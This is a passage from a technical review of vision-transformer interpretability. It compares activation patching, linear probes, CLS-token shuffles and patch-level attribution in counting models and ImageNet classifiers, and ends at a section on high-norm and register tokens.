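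| Rectangle and three squares (4) | Rectangle only (1) | Rectangle and one square | 3 at layers 6–7, 2 at layer 8, 1 at layers 9–11 |
| Rectangle and three squares (4) | Rectangle only (1) | Rectangle and any two squares | Never 4 |

If the rectangle's activations set the count to that of their source image, copying them from the three-object image should give 3 and copying them from the four-object image should give 4, but both gave 2. The activations seem to raise the count without setting it to a specific value. The only one of these swaps that restored the full count also fits this reading, because it only had to raise the answer from 2 to 3.

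The shortfall may have occurred because Huang and Chang restored only the rectangle, so the CLS token and the 46 patch tokens outside it still came from an image with one object. If the later blocks combine evidence from many positions, mixing activations from a one-object and a four-object image could well produce an answer in between.

The obvious check is to swap the squares that are empty in both images (45 in the first pair). Huang and Chang used background tokens as a baseline for their probes but never swapped these squares. Work on vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, suggests that they could matter. In *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025) moved object patches or background patches from one picture into a separate counting prompt and measured the probability that the model gave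 to the original count. For pictures of 10 by 10 patches, the probability was 0.61 with background patches and 0.42 with object patches. For pictures of 3 by 3 patches, which have little free space, it was 0.44 with background patches and 0.48 with object patches.

Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, found something similar for the spatial order of objects. Swapping the tokens of the left and right squares did not reliably change which one the model named. When they also swapped the strips of background around the squares, the answer switched. A vision-language model is very different from a classifier with ten outputs, but these results make it risky to assume that Huang and Chang's model encodes the count mainly in the tokens covering the shapes.

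Huang and Chang ran 20 pairs in all, with different counts, and report that the patterns hold in general. They do not specify whether they replaced the vectors at a block's input or at its output, so every layer boundary could be off by one block.

### What linear probes found at the same depths

For each image, Huang and Chang also took the CLS token, one random object token and one random background token. They trained a separate linear probe on each kind of token to predict the count, from 1 to 10, so chance accuracy is 10%.

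| Layers | Object tokens: swap | Object tokens: probe | CLS: swap | CLS: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Adding or erasing an object changes the count | Low | Count unchanged | Low |
| Middle | Swapping an object present in both images changes the count | Rising, but below 90% | Count unchanged | Rises above 90% |
| Final | Count unchanged | Above 90% | Count follows the source run | High, since the model's own linear head reads the count there |

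Probing and patching give different results for both kinds of token. In the middle layers, a probe can read the count from CLS with over 90% accuracy, yet swapping CLS doesn't change the answer. At the same depths, swapping object tokens can change the answer, although a probe reads the count from them poorly. By the layers where a probe can read object tokens well, swapping them has no effect. A probe can also read the count from background tokens in the final layers.

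### Information that a probe can read and information that a model uses

Information is decodable if a probe can recover it, and used if changing it changes the model's output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that changing a component may strongly affect the output even if that component is only a small part of the mechanism.

The distinction took shape in research on language models, where probes became popular in the second half of the 2010s. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) describes a test on synthetic data in which one property varied randomly and so didn't help with the task. Probes still recovered it at well above chance because the networks had encoded it incidentally. Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021), which Huang and Chang cite, reviews the method's shortcomings. In *Much Easier Said than Done*, researchers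 removed the units that probes had ranked as most selective, and performance fell only in some cases, and then only slightly.

A recent example comes from small transformers that complete nested brackets such as "([{}])". In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) used a probe to estimate how deeply each bracket was nested from the residual stream. On the harder versions of the task, the estimates had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth, but removing the directions that encoded depth did not lower the model's accuracy. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to the opening bracket it had to match lowered accuracy by about 97 percentage points on pairs at least ten positions apart. Blocking a random attention link lowered it by 1.4 points.

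Models do, however, sometimes make slight use of information that a probe can read. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, split a language model's activations into thousands of components and examined those that a truthfulness probe relied on. Removing components that mattered to the probe but little to the model's answer flipped 6% of true-or-false answers, compared with 1% for random components. Removing components that mattered to both flipped up to 27%. In Huang and Chang's model, a middle-layer CLS swap would leave the answer unchanged even if it moved the logit difference halfway to zero.

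### Are the two mismatches equally solid?

Huang and Chang conclude that information can be readable without having an effect, and vice versa. The evidence is better for one of these claims than for the other.

A probe on the middle-layer CLS token names one of ten counts with over 90% accuracy, so the token does contain the count. Missing information therefore can't explain why the swap has no effect. The count can be read from the token but doesn't decide the model's answer. The 90% may not be impressive by itself, though. Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) warn in *Counting Circuits* that on simple synthetic pictures a linear probe can trivially count with over 99% accuracy, even before a vision-language model has processed its input.

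The comparison between the probe and the swap is less fair for object tokens in the middle layers. The probe had to predict the exact count from a single token in unseen images, while the swap only had to change which of two counts the model favored, in a pair of images that differed by one object. Swapping a token can therefore change the model's answer even when the probe can't predict the exact count from that token.

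Suppose that the vector at A contains a rough estimate of the count that also depends on where the shapes lie. To use invented numbers, the estimate might be 1.9 with one object and 2.6 with two in one layout, but 2.8 and 3.4 in another. No threshold separates the one-object images from the two-object images across both layouts, so a probe would make mistakes. But within each layout the estimate is higher with two objects, so a swap between the two runs could raise the model's answer. The results with three and four objects, where the swaps pushed the count up without setting it, are what we would expect from such an estimate.

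The probe for object tokens also had a harder task than the probe for CLS, because its vectors came from all over the grid and from both kinds of shape, while CLS is always at the same position. If it was trained on one token from each training image, it had 750 vectors of 768 numbers each. A linear classifier can fit almost any labels with so few examples, so a poor score on new images may partly reflect a lack of data.

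A better comparison would use a probe that only has to distinguish one object from two, trained on tokens from the same place in the grid as the swap. If that probe also failed while the swap still changed the answer, the case for "used but hardly readable" would be much stronger. A nonlinear probe might still do better, because information that a model uses has to be there in some form, and a linear probe checks for only one form.

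The third mismatch in the table, where object tokens are readable but have no effect in the final layers, is partly due to the CLS readout. *The Explainability Illusion* (Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli, 2026) points out that in most ViT classifiers the training loss does not depend on the patch tokens that leave the last block. If Huang and Chang replaced the vectors at the output of each block, the zero effect at layer 11 was therefore guaranteed. After layers 9 and 10, the remaining blocks (two and one, respectively) could still have carried the count from an object token to CLS, so the zero effect there is evidence about the trained model.

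It is unclear why the count becomes so readable in the late object and background tokens. They might have copied it from CLS, since patch tokens attend to CLS as well as the other way round, and CLS contains an accurate count from the middle layers onwards.

### Reading from objects, writing to CLS

Huang and Chang give what they call a preliminary account of how the count moves through the model. In the early layers, each object is represented at its own position, so adding or removing its tokens changes the count. In the middle layers, attention uses information from the object tokens to form the answer, so swapping them has an effect even though they hold only traces of the total. CLS already contains a fairly accurate count at this stage, but attention is still adding information to it from the patch tokens, so swapping CLS doesn't decide the answer. By the final layers, attention has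 stopped updating the count in CLS, and changes to the object tokens no longer affect the answer.

The account fits the order of events, and something similar happens when a much larger model counts. Che and colleagues made 100 pairs of pictures of black dots and swapped activations in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model. Swapping all the image tokens strongly affected the count up to about layer 15. After that the effect dropped sharply, while the effect of swapping the last prompt token, from which the model produces its answer, rose to a peak at layer 23. In this model too, the count stays in the image tokens for much of the network before it moves to the last token.

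The explanation for CLS in the middle layers needs more support. Blocks only add to the residual stream, so a CLS token that carries a "two" into the one-object run still contains it when the next blocks add their updates. The explanation works only if those updates outweigh or cancel the "two". They may well do so, but Huang and Chang did not measure how large the updates are.

The count in the middle-layer CLS token could also be a by-product that later blocks never use, like the nesting depth in the bracket models. Both explanations predict that swapping CLS at that depth does not change the answer. Preventing CLS from attending to the patch tokens from the middle layers onwards might distinguish them. The model should still answer correctly if later blocks can use the count in CLS, and fail if the count is a by-product. Huang and Chang swapped patch tokens only at object positions. Swapping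 all 49 at once would also show how much the CLS token from the other run still contributes at each depth.

Their account also doesn't explain why copying A into the one-object run gave a 2 in the middle layers, while copying B did so only in the early ones. If attention reads the count from object tokens in the middle layers, B's three tokens should work as well as A's, since they come from the same two-object run. Perhaps the later blocks take the count mainly from certain shapes, or perhaps A's token, which still came from the one-object run when B was copied, was enough to keep the answer at 1. Copying A and B together would test the second idea.

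### Counting black shapes and classifying photographs

All of these results come from one model at one point in training. Another training run could produce a different mechanism, even with the same architecture and images. Sharma and colleagues saw this in a second task, where small transformers had to match a verb to its subject. They trained four models that differed only in the random seed, and all were more than 99% accurate. Blocking attention from the verb to the subject reduced three of them to chance accuracy, but not the fourth. Repeating Huang and Chang's six swaps on a few more counting models would take little compute and would show which of the layer ranges are stable across training runs.

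The images are synthetic, so the edits change only the removed object's pixels, which makes the effect at A convincing. But the images are also a limitation, because the background is blank, every object is black, and the model can count without information about texture, colour or parts.

Counting also differs from classification because a black square contains no information about how many others there are, so the model has to combine information from across the grid. A patch on a goldfish may be orange and scaly, which is good evidence for the class before any attention step. Murphy's model without attention shows how well a model can classify from such local evidence. A classifier may therefore depend less on moving information between objects than a counting model does, and we can't infer from the effect at A whether the vector at the rim of the bowl comes to contain "goldfish".

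The late role of CLS looks less specific to counting. *Lab Note* (2026) reports that in several photo classifiers, swapping CLS tokens between images also does no harm until the last layers, although probes can decode some class information from CLS much earlier.

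## When does the CLS token begin to matter in models that classify photographs?

*Lab Note*, published in January 2026 by a researcher with the handle lrast, describes an experiment on five pretrained models using photographs from ImageNet-1k, which has 1,000 classes. For one layer at a time, lrast shuffled the CLS tokens within batches of 128 photographs, so that each photograph continued through the network with its own patch tokens and the CLS token of a random member of its batch. This is activation patching at the CLS position with a random source image, scored by how many photographs the model still classifies correctly.

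The source photograph nearly always shows another class, so a model that answered only from the foreign token would be right less than 1% of the time. Most of those correct answers would occur because about one token per batch returns to its own photograph. To measure how much class information the shuffle could remove, lrast also trained a linear probe at each layer to predict the class from unshuffled CLS tokens.

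In all five models, probe accuracy rose gradually with depth, but shuffling did no harm until the last layers. Huang and Chang's counting model behaved the same way when they swapped its CLS token.

### How much class information is there to lose?

Swapping CLS at an early layer could be harmless simply because CLS contains no class information yet. For the plain ViT, lrast also checked this by feeding the CLS vector from each layer to the model's final head. After layer 5, the right class came first for only about 10% of photographs. *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space* (Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig, 2023) uses a score based on the rank of the right class. On that score, the result was about 95%, which means the right class ranked around 50th out of 1,000 on average. CLS already contains a good deal of class information at that depth, though rarely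 enough to identify the class.

Probes trained separately for each layer did much better than the final head, so the way CLS encodes the class seems to change from layer to layer.

In other models, the CLS token carries less class information in the early layers. Parodi and Segado (2026), in *How Register Tokens Reshape Information Flow in Vision Transformers*, trained probes on small versions of DINOv2 and DINOv3 with register tokens, which are extra learned vectors that don't correspond to any patch of the image. Up to layer 8, probe accuracy stayed below 6% in DINOv2 and below 14% in DINOv3. By the end of the network, probes on CLS reached 67.3% and 61.9%. If the CLS token of such a model is swapped at layer 5, we should expect no effect, however later blocks use its content. A swap with no effect is more interesting at layers where a probe does well.

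Parodi and Segado also set the final CLS vector of DINOv2 to zero, and accuracy fell from 73.2% to 0.1%. We can learn little about the trained network from this drop, because the classifier's only input is CLS. When that vector is all zeros, the classifier gives every photograph the same answer, which is right for about one photograph in 1,000.

### What each readout does to the result

The five models in *Lab Note* don't all classify from CLS, and this changes what a shuffle can do.

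| Model | What the head reads | Effect of shuffling CLS |
|---|---|---|
| ViT | CLS | None until the last layers, then a fall to chance |
| BEiT | CLS | None until the last layers, then a fall to chance |
| DeiT | Average of CLS and a distillation token | Late loss, reduced by the distillation token |
| DINOv2 | CLS joined to the average of the patch tokens | Late loss, reduced by the patch tokens |
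| CLIP | Average of the patch tokens | Little at any layer |

For ViT and BEiT, the readout guarantees the fall to chance at the very end, so only its starting depth is a finding.

DeiT has a second learned token, the distillation token, which its developers trained to reproduce the predictions of a convolutional network, an older kind of image model. When CLS carries the wrong class into the head, the distillation token can still supply the right one. In DINOv2, the averaged patch tokens can also supply the right class. To isolate the effect of CLS, lrast switched off these extra inputs and repeated the shuffles. Both models' accuracy then fell to chance in the last layer, which also confirms that the shuffling code worked.

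Switching off the extra input reduced DINOv2's accuracy by a roughly constant amount wherever the shuffle took place, but reduced DeiT's only when the shuffle came late. *Lab Note* suggests that joining two vectors makes a model behave differently from averaging them, though lrast didn't test this. This is plausible because a linear head trained on a joined vector learns to rely on both halves, so it loses accuracy without the second half even when CLS is intact. DeiT's two tokens can each support a prediction alone, so dropping one has little effect until a late shuffle corrupts the other.

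DeiT's two tokens can each support a prediction alone, so dropping one costs little until a late shuffle spoils the other.

CLIP is the exception. Its developers trained it with a CLS readout, but the version that lrast tested classifies from the average of the patch tokens, through a linear head that lrast trained. Shuffled CLS content can then affect the answer only if patch tokens pick it up through attention. The shuffles had little effect at any layer, so this indirect route contributes little to accuracy. The shuffles can't show when the answer would come to depend on CLS in a CLIP model that reads it. A probe on the final CLS token was more accurate than the average-pooling readout, which had poor accuracy.

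In *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025), linear probes on a larger CLIP model, ViT-L/14, recovered less class information from CLS than from ordinary patch tokens in the middle layers, but more from CLS in the final layers.

### Why an early swap can leave the answer intact

Because blocks only add to the residual stream, the final CLS vector in a model with 12 blocks is the vector after block $l$ plus everything that the later blocks write:

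$$h^{12}_{\text{CLS}} = h^{l}_{\text{CLS}} + \sum_{k=l+1}^{12}\left(a^{k}_{\text{CLS}} + m^{k}_{\text{CLS}}\right),$$

where $a^k$ is the update from the attention step of block $k$ and $m^k$ the update from its MLP. A swap after block $l$ replaces the first term. The later attention steps still collect their values mainly from the patch tokens, and those belong to the target image.

A toy model with two numbers per vector shows the consequence. The first number is the score for "goldfish" and the second is the score for "school bus". All values are invented, and the example leaves out normalisation.

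| | Goldfish photograph | School-bus photograph |
|---|---|---|
| CLS after block 4 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Added by blocks 5 to 10 | (4, 1) | (1, 4) |
| Added by blocks 11 and 12 | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Final CLS | (7, 1) | (1, 7) |

After block 4, a probe can tell the two photographs apart perfectly. Now put the bus's CLS token into the goldfish run at that depth. If the later blocks write what they would have written anyway, the final vector is

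$$(0,1) + (4,1) + (2,0) = (6,2),$$

and the answer is still "goldfish". Its lead has shrunk from 6 to 4, which is one sixth of the way to the bus run's −6, but accuracy doesn't register the change.

The same swap after block 10 inserts (1, 5), and only the last two blocks can respond:

$$(1,5) + (2,0) = (3,5).$$

The model now predicts "school bus". By block 10, the patched-in CLS vector contains more class information than the remaining blocks can outweigh, although the model uses CLS the same way at both depths.

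A sharp drop in accuracy is therefore compatible with a gradual build-up in CLS, but where in the network it occurs is still informative. If all 12 blocks contributed equally, the answer in a symmetrical pair like this one would flip about halfway up the network. In the photo classifiers it flips much later, which suggests that the late blocks either add more to CLS than the early ones or correct a CLS token that doesn't match the patches.

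Unlike in the toy model, real updates depend on the vector that receives them. The model computes the CLS token's query from that token's own vector, so a CLS token from the bus photograph may attend to different squares of the goldfish photograph than the original CLS token would have. It also attends to itself, and the MLP processes the resulting mixture.

### Does early CLS content have any use?

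lrast concludes that the network never actually uses the information in early CLS tokens. The shuffles don't support a claim that strong. They show that the model can do without this information, or even with misleading information in its place, and still rank the right class first. A loss of one third of the lead, as in the toy example, would be a real use that accuracy misses. Measuring the logit of the right class against its nearest rival after each shuffle would settle how large the effect is.

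In a follow-up experiment on a ViT tested on 200 classes, lrast shuffled the CLS token at one layer and then probed all later layers. Probes at the earliest and latest layers were fairly insensitive to earlier shuffles, but those in the middle of the network lost accuracy even when the shuffle was several layers back. Middle layers thus seem to build on class information already in CLS, while later blocks seem to repair the damage using the patch tokens.

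*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) suggests something similar. A transcoder replaces a model's MLPs and expresses their outputs through features that people can inspect, and a cross-layer transcoder also records which earlier layers those features come from. Most of the attribution for patch tokens went to the layer itself, while attribution for the final CLS token was spread over many preceding layers. This doesn't contradict the shuffle results, since a layer can contribute to the final CLS token without determining which class the model predicts. Some of the contribution may also be the same for every image, so a swap between images wouldn't change it.

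Early CLS content can also matter for more than the class. Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, found that patch tokens in DINOv2-L take information from CLS in the middle layers and that limiting this changes the patch vectors.

### Older evidence: keeping the image out of CLS

Several years before these shuffles, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?*, removed the CLS token from the first 11 blocks of a trained ViT-B/16, so that the patch tokens attended only to one another. Before block 12 they inserted a CLS token obtained by running the network on CLS alone, without an image. This token was the same for every photograph, so any information about the image in the final CLS vector had to arrive in the last block.

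The model still classified 78.61% of the ImageNet validation photographs correctly, compared with 84.20% normally. The right class was among its top five answers for 94.18%, compared with 97.16%. So one block is enough to move most of what the classifier needs from the patch tokens to CLS.

Ghiasi and colleagues concluded that CLS captures global information mostly in the last layer, rather than gradually throughout the network. That conclusion needs correcting, because the probes in *Lab Note* show class information accumulating in CLS well before the last layer. The isolation experiment shows that the model can still classify photographs without this build-up, though its performance drops by 5.6 percentage points. The drop is hard to interpret because the intervention also stopped patch tokens from attending to CLS, and the inserted token came from a run with no image, a situation that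 never occurred in training.

The isolation experiment and the shuffles also differ in what they put into CLS. In the isolation experiment, CLS reaches the last block without image information, so nothing in it counteracts the class information that the block writes. A late shuffle inserts a CLS token from another photograph, which already contains evidence for the wrong class that the last block has to outweigh. This is why a model can still classify photographs after losing 11 blocks of CLS processing, yet fail when it receives another photograph's CLS token near the end.

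In *Going deeper with Image Transformers*, Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2021) trained models that add the CLS token only in later blocks. They suspected that guiding attention between patches and summarising the image for the classifier is too much for the same weights in a standard ViT. Their test model was DeiT-Small, which has 12 blocks.

| CLS token enters after | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
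| 0 blocks (standard) | 79.9% |
| 2, 4 or 8 blocks | 80.0% |
| 10 blocks | 80.5% |
| 11 blocks | 80.3% |
| Never (average of patch tokens) | 80.3% |

The table is good evidence that an early CLS token is unnecessary, but only weak evidence that a late one is better, since gaps of a few tenths of a point may be chance. The model whose CLS token had only one block to collect class information did at least as well as the standard design. This suggests that much of the 5.6-point loss in the isolation experiment came from changing a network that had not been trained with that change.

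In CaiT, Touvron and colleagues also stopped updating the patch tokens once CLS was inserted, so the last blocks, called class-attention blocks, update only CLS. A model with twelve ordinary blocks followed by two class-attention blocks reached 80.8% accuracy, though with slightly more parameters than the standard model. With ten ordinary blocks and two class-attention blocks, accuracy was 80.3%, the same as with average pooling.

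These results come from models that learned to work without an early CLS token, so they don't show how a standard model uses its own. The 2026 shuffles partly fill this gap. In a DeiT that carries CLS through every block, substituting a wrong CLS token also does little harm until late in the network, much as if the token had only just been inserted. More recently, Marouani and colleagues have tried a milder separation of CLS and patch tokens. They keep CLS in the sequence and let it interact with the patches through attention, but process it with some specialised layers.

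### Class information in the patch tokens

If the later blocks can restore the class in CLS, the patch tokens must contain it. Ghiasi and colleagues tested this after the last block by applying the model's classification head, trained only on CLS, to one final patch token at a time. The head classified 75.75% of photographs correctly on average across positions, and 80.16% at the best position. They concluded that the last block acts much like average pooling, mixing the tokens so thoroughly that all of them end up with roughly the same information.

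Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, had reached a different conclusion. In their CLS-trained ViT, probes on individual tokens performed very poorly, which they took as confirmation that CLS has a crucial role in gathering class information. The two studies used different models and tests, so neither result refutes the other. They differ less on when CLS begins to matter. When Raghu and colleagues averaged all tokens of the CLS-trained model, probes on the average did as well as probes on CLS alone until the last several layers, where they stopped improving and the CLS probes did better.

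The image tokens don't seem to get their class information from CLS. When Vilas and colleagues removed the attention between the image tokens and CLS, the final head could still identify the class from the same share of image tokens.

Before the last layer, much of the information in patch tokens stays tied to its place in the image. Ghiasi and colleagues picked photographs that strongly activated a feature and blacked out a growing share of the patches where it was active. In every layer except the last, the feature's activity fell roughly in proportion to the number of patches blacked out.

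## Do the positions that matter lie on the object?

If the information in patch tokens stays close to where it came from, the tokens that carry the class in the middle of the network should be those that cover the object. Two studies from 2026 tested this with activation patching and got opposite results. *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching* (Izadi, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) found that the most important patch lay on the object in 73 to 83% of photographs for three large models, but in only 41% for a fourth. *Where To Look?* (Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh, 2026) found almost no relation between a token's importance and its overlap with the object. Both studies included CLIP, so a difference between models can't fully explain the disagreement.

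### Inserting nine tokens into a white image

Izadi and colleagues call their method CAAP. It gives every patch of a photograph a score for one class, say "goldfish":

1. Run the model on the photograph and on a plain white image, and save the patch tokens after every block of both runs.
2. Choose a patch and its immediate neighbours, which together form a 3 by 3 group.
3. In the white image's run, use the photograph's tokens at these nine positions, from the first block to about two thirds of the depth (block 16 in a model with 24 blocks).
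4. Recompute the CLS token through the network, so that it attends to nine tokens from the photograph and to white ones everywhere else. After block 16, let the nine tokens develop further as well.
5. Read the probability of "goldfish" from CLS and enter it in the map at the central patch.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for every other patch.

The entries are probabilities, not recovery scores. The patches rank the same either way, because all patches of one photograph share the same clean and corrupted outputs.

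The patch tokens outside the group keep their values from the white run throughout, so the nine tokens inside it can influence CLS only directly. In an ordinary swap, they could also influence their neighbours, which could then pass the information on. The restriction also makes CAAP fast, because the model can process one copy of CLS per patch in a single pass, with each copy attending to its own nine tokens from the photograph.

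By block 16, a token over plain water could contain enough information about the fish to get a high score. The method therefore doesn't guarantee that high scores will fall on the object, so it is a real finding if they do.

### Why nine tokens, and why two thirds of the depth?

Izadi and colleagues found that a single token did worse than a plus-shaped group or groups of 3 by 3 and 5 by 5 tokens. They explain that one token among so many blank ones often provides too little signal. CLIP-L/14 cuts a 224 by 224 pixel image into 256 patches. If CLS attended equally to all positions, one token would get 0.4% of its attention and nine tokens would get 3.5%. Neighbouring tokens also tend to hold different parts of the same object, which may be enough to identify it only when combined.

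Larger groups make the map less sharp. Some of the fish's effect is attributed to a patch of water next to the goldfish, because the patch's group includes tokens that cover the fish.

Izadi and colleagues chose the depth by starting at the first block and varying the last patched block from 1 to 23. The maps were best at intermediate depths. Attention weights suggest why. In the early layers, patches on an object increasingly attend to other patches on the same object, so their tokens collect evidence about it. Later they attend more to the background, and their tokens become less specific to one location. This fits Ghiasi and colleagues' result for the last block. If the model's head can predict the class from almost any final patch token, inserting final tokens would give every patch a similar score.

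The choice of blank image mattered little. Black, white, the average colour and two kinds of noise gave similar results.

Izadi and colleagues compared these settings on the same 500 ImageNet photographs they used to compute the final scores. The settings may therefore suit those photographs slightly too well, though the results were stable over a broad range of middle layers.

### How well do the maps match the object?

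To compute the deletion score, a program removes pixels from the photograph, starting with those the map ranks highest, and records how the probability of the class falls. The score is the area under the probability curve, so lower is better. For the insertion score, the program starts with a blurred photograph and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so higher is better. The pointing game counts how often the highest point of the map lies inside a hand-drawn outline of the object.

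| Model | Deletion | Insertion | Pointing game | Pointing game with pixels instead of activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 42.7 | 73.4 | 73.4% | 61.7% |
| CLIP-L/14 | 34.4 | 75.9 | 74.2% | 59.4% |
| DeiT3-L/16 | 31.6 | 64.8 | 82.8% | 62.5% |
| DINOv2-L/14 | 43.1 | 80.1 | 41.4% | 52.3% |

CAAP had the best deletion score in all four models and the best insertion score in all but DeiT3, compared with ten other ways of making such maps. Both scores are measured by changing pixels, while CAAP builds its map from tokens. The good scores therefore mean that the tokens with class information mostly lie over the pixels that the model's prediction depends on.

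In pictures with several animals, the map for each class also highlighted the matching animal, for example the dog for "dog". The tokens on each animal therefore seem to carry that animal's class and not just a general summary of the picture.

The pointing percentages correspond to 94, 95, 106 and 53 hits in 128 photographs, in the order of the table. The probability that a random point hits the object equals the fraction of the picture the object covers, so 41% may not be far above chance if the objects are large.

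The last column shows the results of pasting the nine patches into the white image as pixels and running the model on that image from the start. For three models, this finds the object less often than inserting activations does. For DINOv2-L, it finds the object more often, in 67 photographs instead of 53. With so few photographs, this difference could be chance, but the gap between DINOv2-L and the other three models is too large to be chance.

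For DINOv2-L, the map as a whole separates the object from the background slightly better with activations (a score of 52.8) than with pixels (48.1), even though its highest point lands on the background more often with activations. We would expect this pattern if a few background tokens contained a lot of class information.

### Restoring single tokens in CLIP

Kumar S and colleagues used phrases instead of class labels and measured how well CLIP's vector for a picture matched its vector for a phrase such as "the lady with the blue shirt". They added noise to the picture, restored one token's value from the clean run after one layer, and computed the recovery score from the change in this match.

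They then compared each token's recovery with the position of its patch. The data include a box around the person or object that the phrase describes, and the overlap between a patch $P$ and the box $B$ is

$$\mathrm{IoU}(P,B) = \frac{\text{area of } P \cap B}{\text{area of } P \cup B},$$

which stands for "intersection over union". Over 100 samples, the correlation between recovery and overlap was 0.062. It rose a little in later layers but stayed weak. In their main example, one token had a recovery of 0.718 and an overlap of only 0.049, and several other highly ranked tokens had no overlap at all. Kumar S and colleagues conclude that a token can strongly influence the output without lying on the object that the phrase refers to.

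### A patch inside a large box has a small overlap score

Intersection over union is a standard way to compare two boxes of similar size. It works badly for comparing one small patch with a large box. If the box covers the area of $n$ patches and the patch lies completely inside it, the intersection is one patch and the union is $n$ patches, so

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{1}{n}.$$

The example token's overlap of 0.049 doesn't by itself mean that the token is off target. An overlap of about 1/20 could come from a token entirely inside a box of about 20 patches around the lady, or from one half inside a box of about 10 patches.

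The effect on the correlation depends on how Kumar S and colleagues computed it, which they don't specify. The box's size cancels out if they computed the correlation within each picture, because all patches fully inside the box have the same score, but not if they pooled the tokens of all pictures.

Suppose two pictures have 49 patches each, with a box of 4 patches in one and 25 in the other. Suppose also that every token inside a box has a recovery of 1 and every token outside has a recovery of 0. Importance and position then match perfectly, but the pooled correlation is about 0.62 instead of 1 because the overlap scores inside the boxes are 0.25 in the first picture and 0.04 in the second. With boxes of 1 and 25 patches, the correlation is 0.34.

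Box size can therefore lower the correlation a great deal, but in these examples it stays far above 0.062. Other features of the experiment could explain part of the remaining gap. Izadi and colleagues found that single tokens often carry too little signal, and in Kumar S and colleagues' experiment the restored token is surrounded by noisy ones. Most tokens on the lady may have a recovery close to zero because none of them is enough alone. A few pictures in which the noise hardly changed the match could also produce extreme recovery scores and hide a relation that holds in the others.

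### Was CLS among the tokens?

CLIP normally computes its picture vector from the final CLS token. Restoring CLS after the last block therefore gives a recovery of exactly 1 for every picture, and restoring it a few blocks earlier may also have a large effect. But CLS doesn't correspond to any patch. If Kumar S and colleagues included it and gave it an overlap of zero, some of the most important tokens in their data would count as "outside the object" in every picture.

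They write that they mapped each vision token to its image patch, which suggests that they left out CLS, but they don't say so. An indexing error could also have assigned CLS to the patch in the top left corner. The token with an overlap of 0.049 is probably not CLS, since the object's bounding box would have to reach that corner for the two to overlap. The highly ranked tokens without any overlap are harder to judge. They are good evidence that a position off the object can matter if they are patch tokens, but not if they are CLS at several late layers, because CLS has no position in the image.

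### The same experiment in larger models

Kumar S and colleagues repeated the experiment in six larger models that answer questions about pictures, using two ways of corrupting the picture. The correlations were between −0.02 and 0.09. Several of these models had single tokens with a large effect, so a complete lack of important tokens can't explain the low correlations.

They also counted how many tokens two "top $k$" lists shared, presumably the tokens with the highest recovery and those with the highest overlap with the target. They don't give $k$, but their numbers fit lists of ten. In LLaVA-1.5, which divides a picture into 576 patches, the lists shared about two tokens on average. Two random lists of ten would share 10 × 10 / 576 ≈ 0.17. If this reading of the lists is right, important tokens lay on the target more than ten times as often as chance would predict.

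Even this probably understates the match. If a box covers 100 patches, they all tie for the highest overlap, but the list can contain only ten. Even if the ten important tokens all lay inside the box, on average only one of them would be on the list.

Kumar S and colleagues' results don't show how often important tokens lie on the object. A better measure wouldn't change the finding that some tokens with no overlap have high recovery, provided that these are patch tokens. One better measure would be the share of the total recovery that falls inside the box, compared with the box's share of the picture. If a box covers 20% of the picture and its tokens account for 60% of the recovery, position clearly matters. The pointing game would also work, and would allow a direct comparison with CAAP.

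The two studies might still disagree after that. A phrase can match a picture because of the picture's setting. Noise over the whole picture hides the setting too, so restoring a background token can legitimately help. In CAAP, the background is white, and the question is which nine tokens are enough for a class.

### Tokens that stop describing their own patch

The information that attention adds to a patch token can eventually outweigh the token's original information about its own patch. The most extreme cases are high-norm tokens, which Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) were the first to study systematically, in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*.

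In the largest DINOv2 model, most final patch tokens had a norm (vector length) below 100, but 2.37% had one above 150. These high-norm tokens began to differ from the others around layer 15 of 40, and they appeared only after the first third of training. Of six model sizes, only the three largest had them. In OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, and in DeiT-III (DeiT3 in the table above), they also appeared in the base size.

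High-norm tokens typically sat on patches that looked much like their four neighbours, such as a uniform background. Darcet and colleagues trained linear probes on single tokens to find out what they contained:

| Token | Position in the grid | ImageNet class | Aircraft model | Car model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patch token | 41.7% | 65.8% | 17.1% | 10.8% |
| High-norm token | 22.8% | 69.0% | 79.1% | 85.2% |
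| CLS token | – | 86.0% | 87.3% | 91.5% |

High-norm tokens usually lie on the background, but they contain far more information than ordinary tokens about the type of aircraft or car in the picture. On ImageNet their advantage is only about three percentage points, because a probe on a random ordinary token already predicts the right class two thirds of the time. High-norm tokens contain less information about their own position, and probes reconstructed the pixels of their patches less accurately.

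Darcet and colleagues suggest that a large model learns to recognise patches with little information of their own and reuses their tokens to store, process and retrieve information about the whole picture. The probes support the claim that these tokens hold information about the whole picture, but don't show that the model retrieves it.

Some later work seems to contradict even the first part. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes the size of these tokens as fairly stable across pictures and compares them to fixed bias terms. A token that was nearly the same for every picture couldn't identify a car. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, found an explanation in register tokens, which take over the role of high-norm patch tokens in newer models. Between pictures, the vectors of one register token had an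 average cosine similarity of 0.9989, so they look almost identical. But a few very large numbers in the vector caused nearly all of this similarity. The normalisation before attention shrinks these numbers, and what remains can depend on the picture.

### Does the class depend on high-norm tokens?

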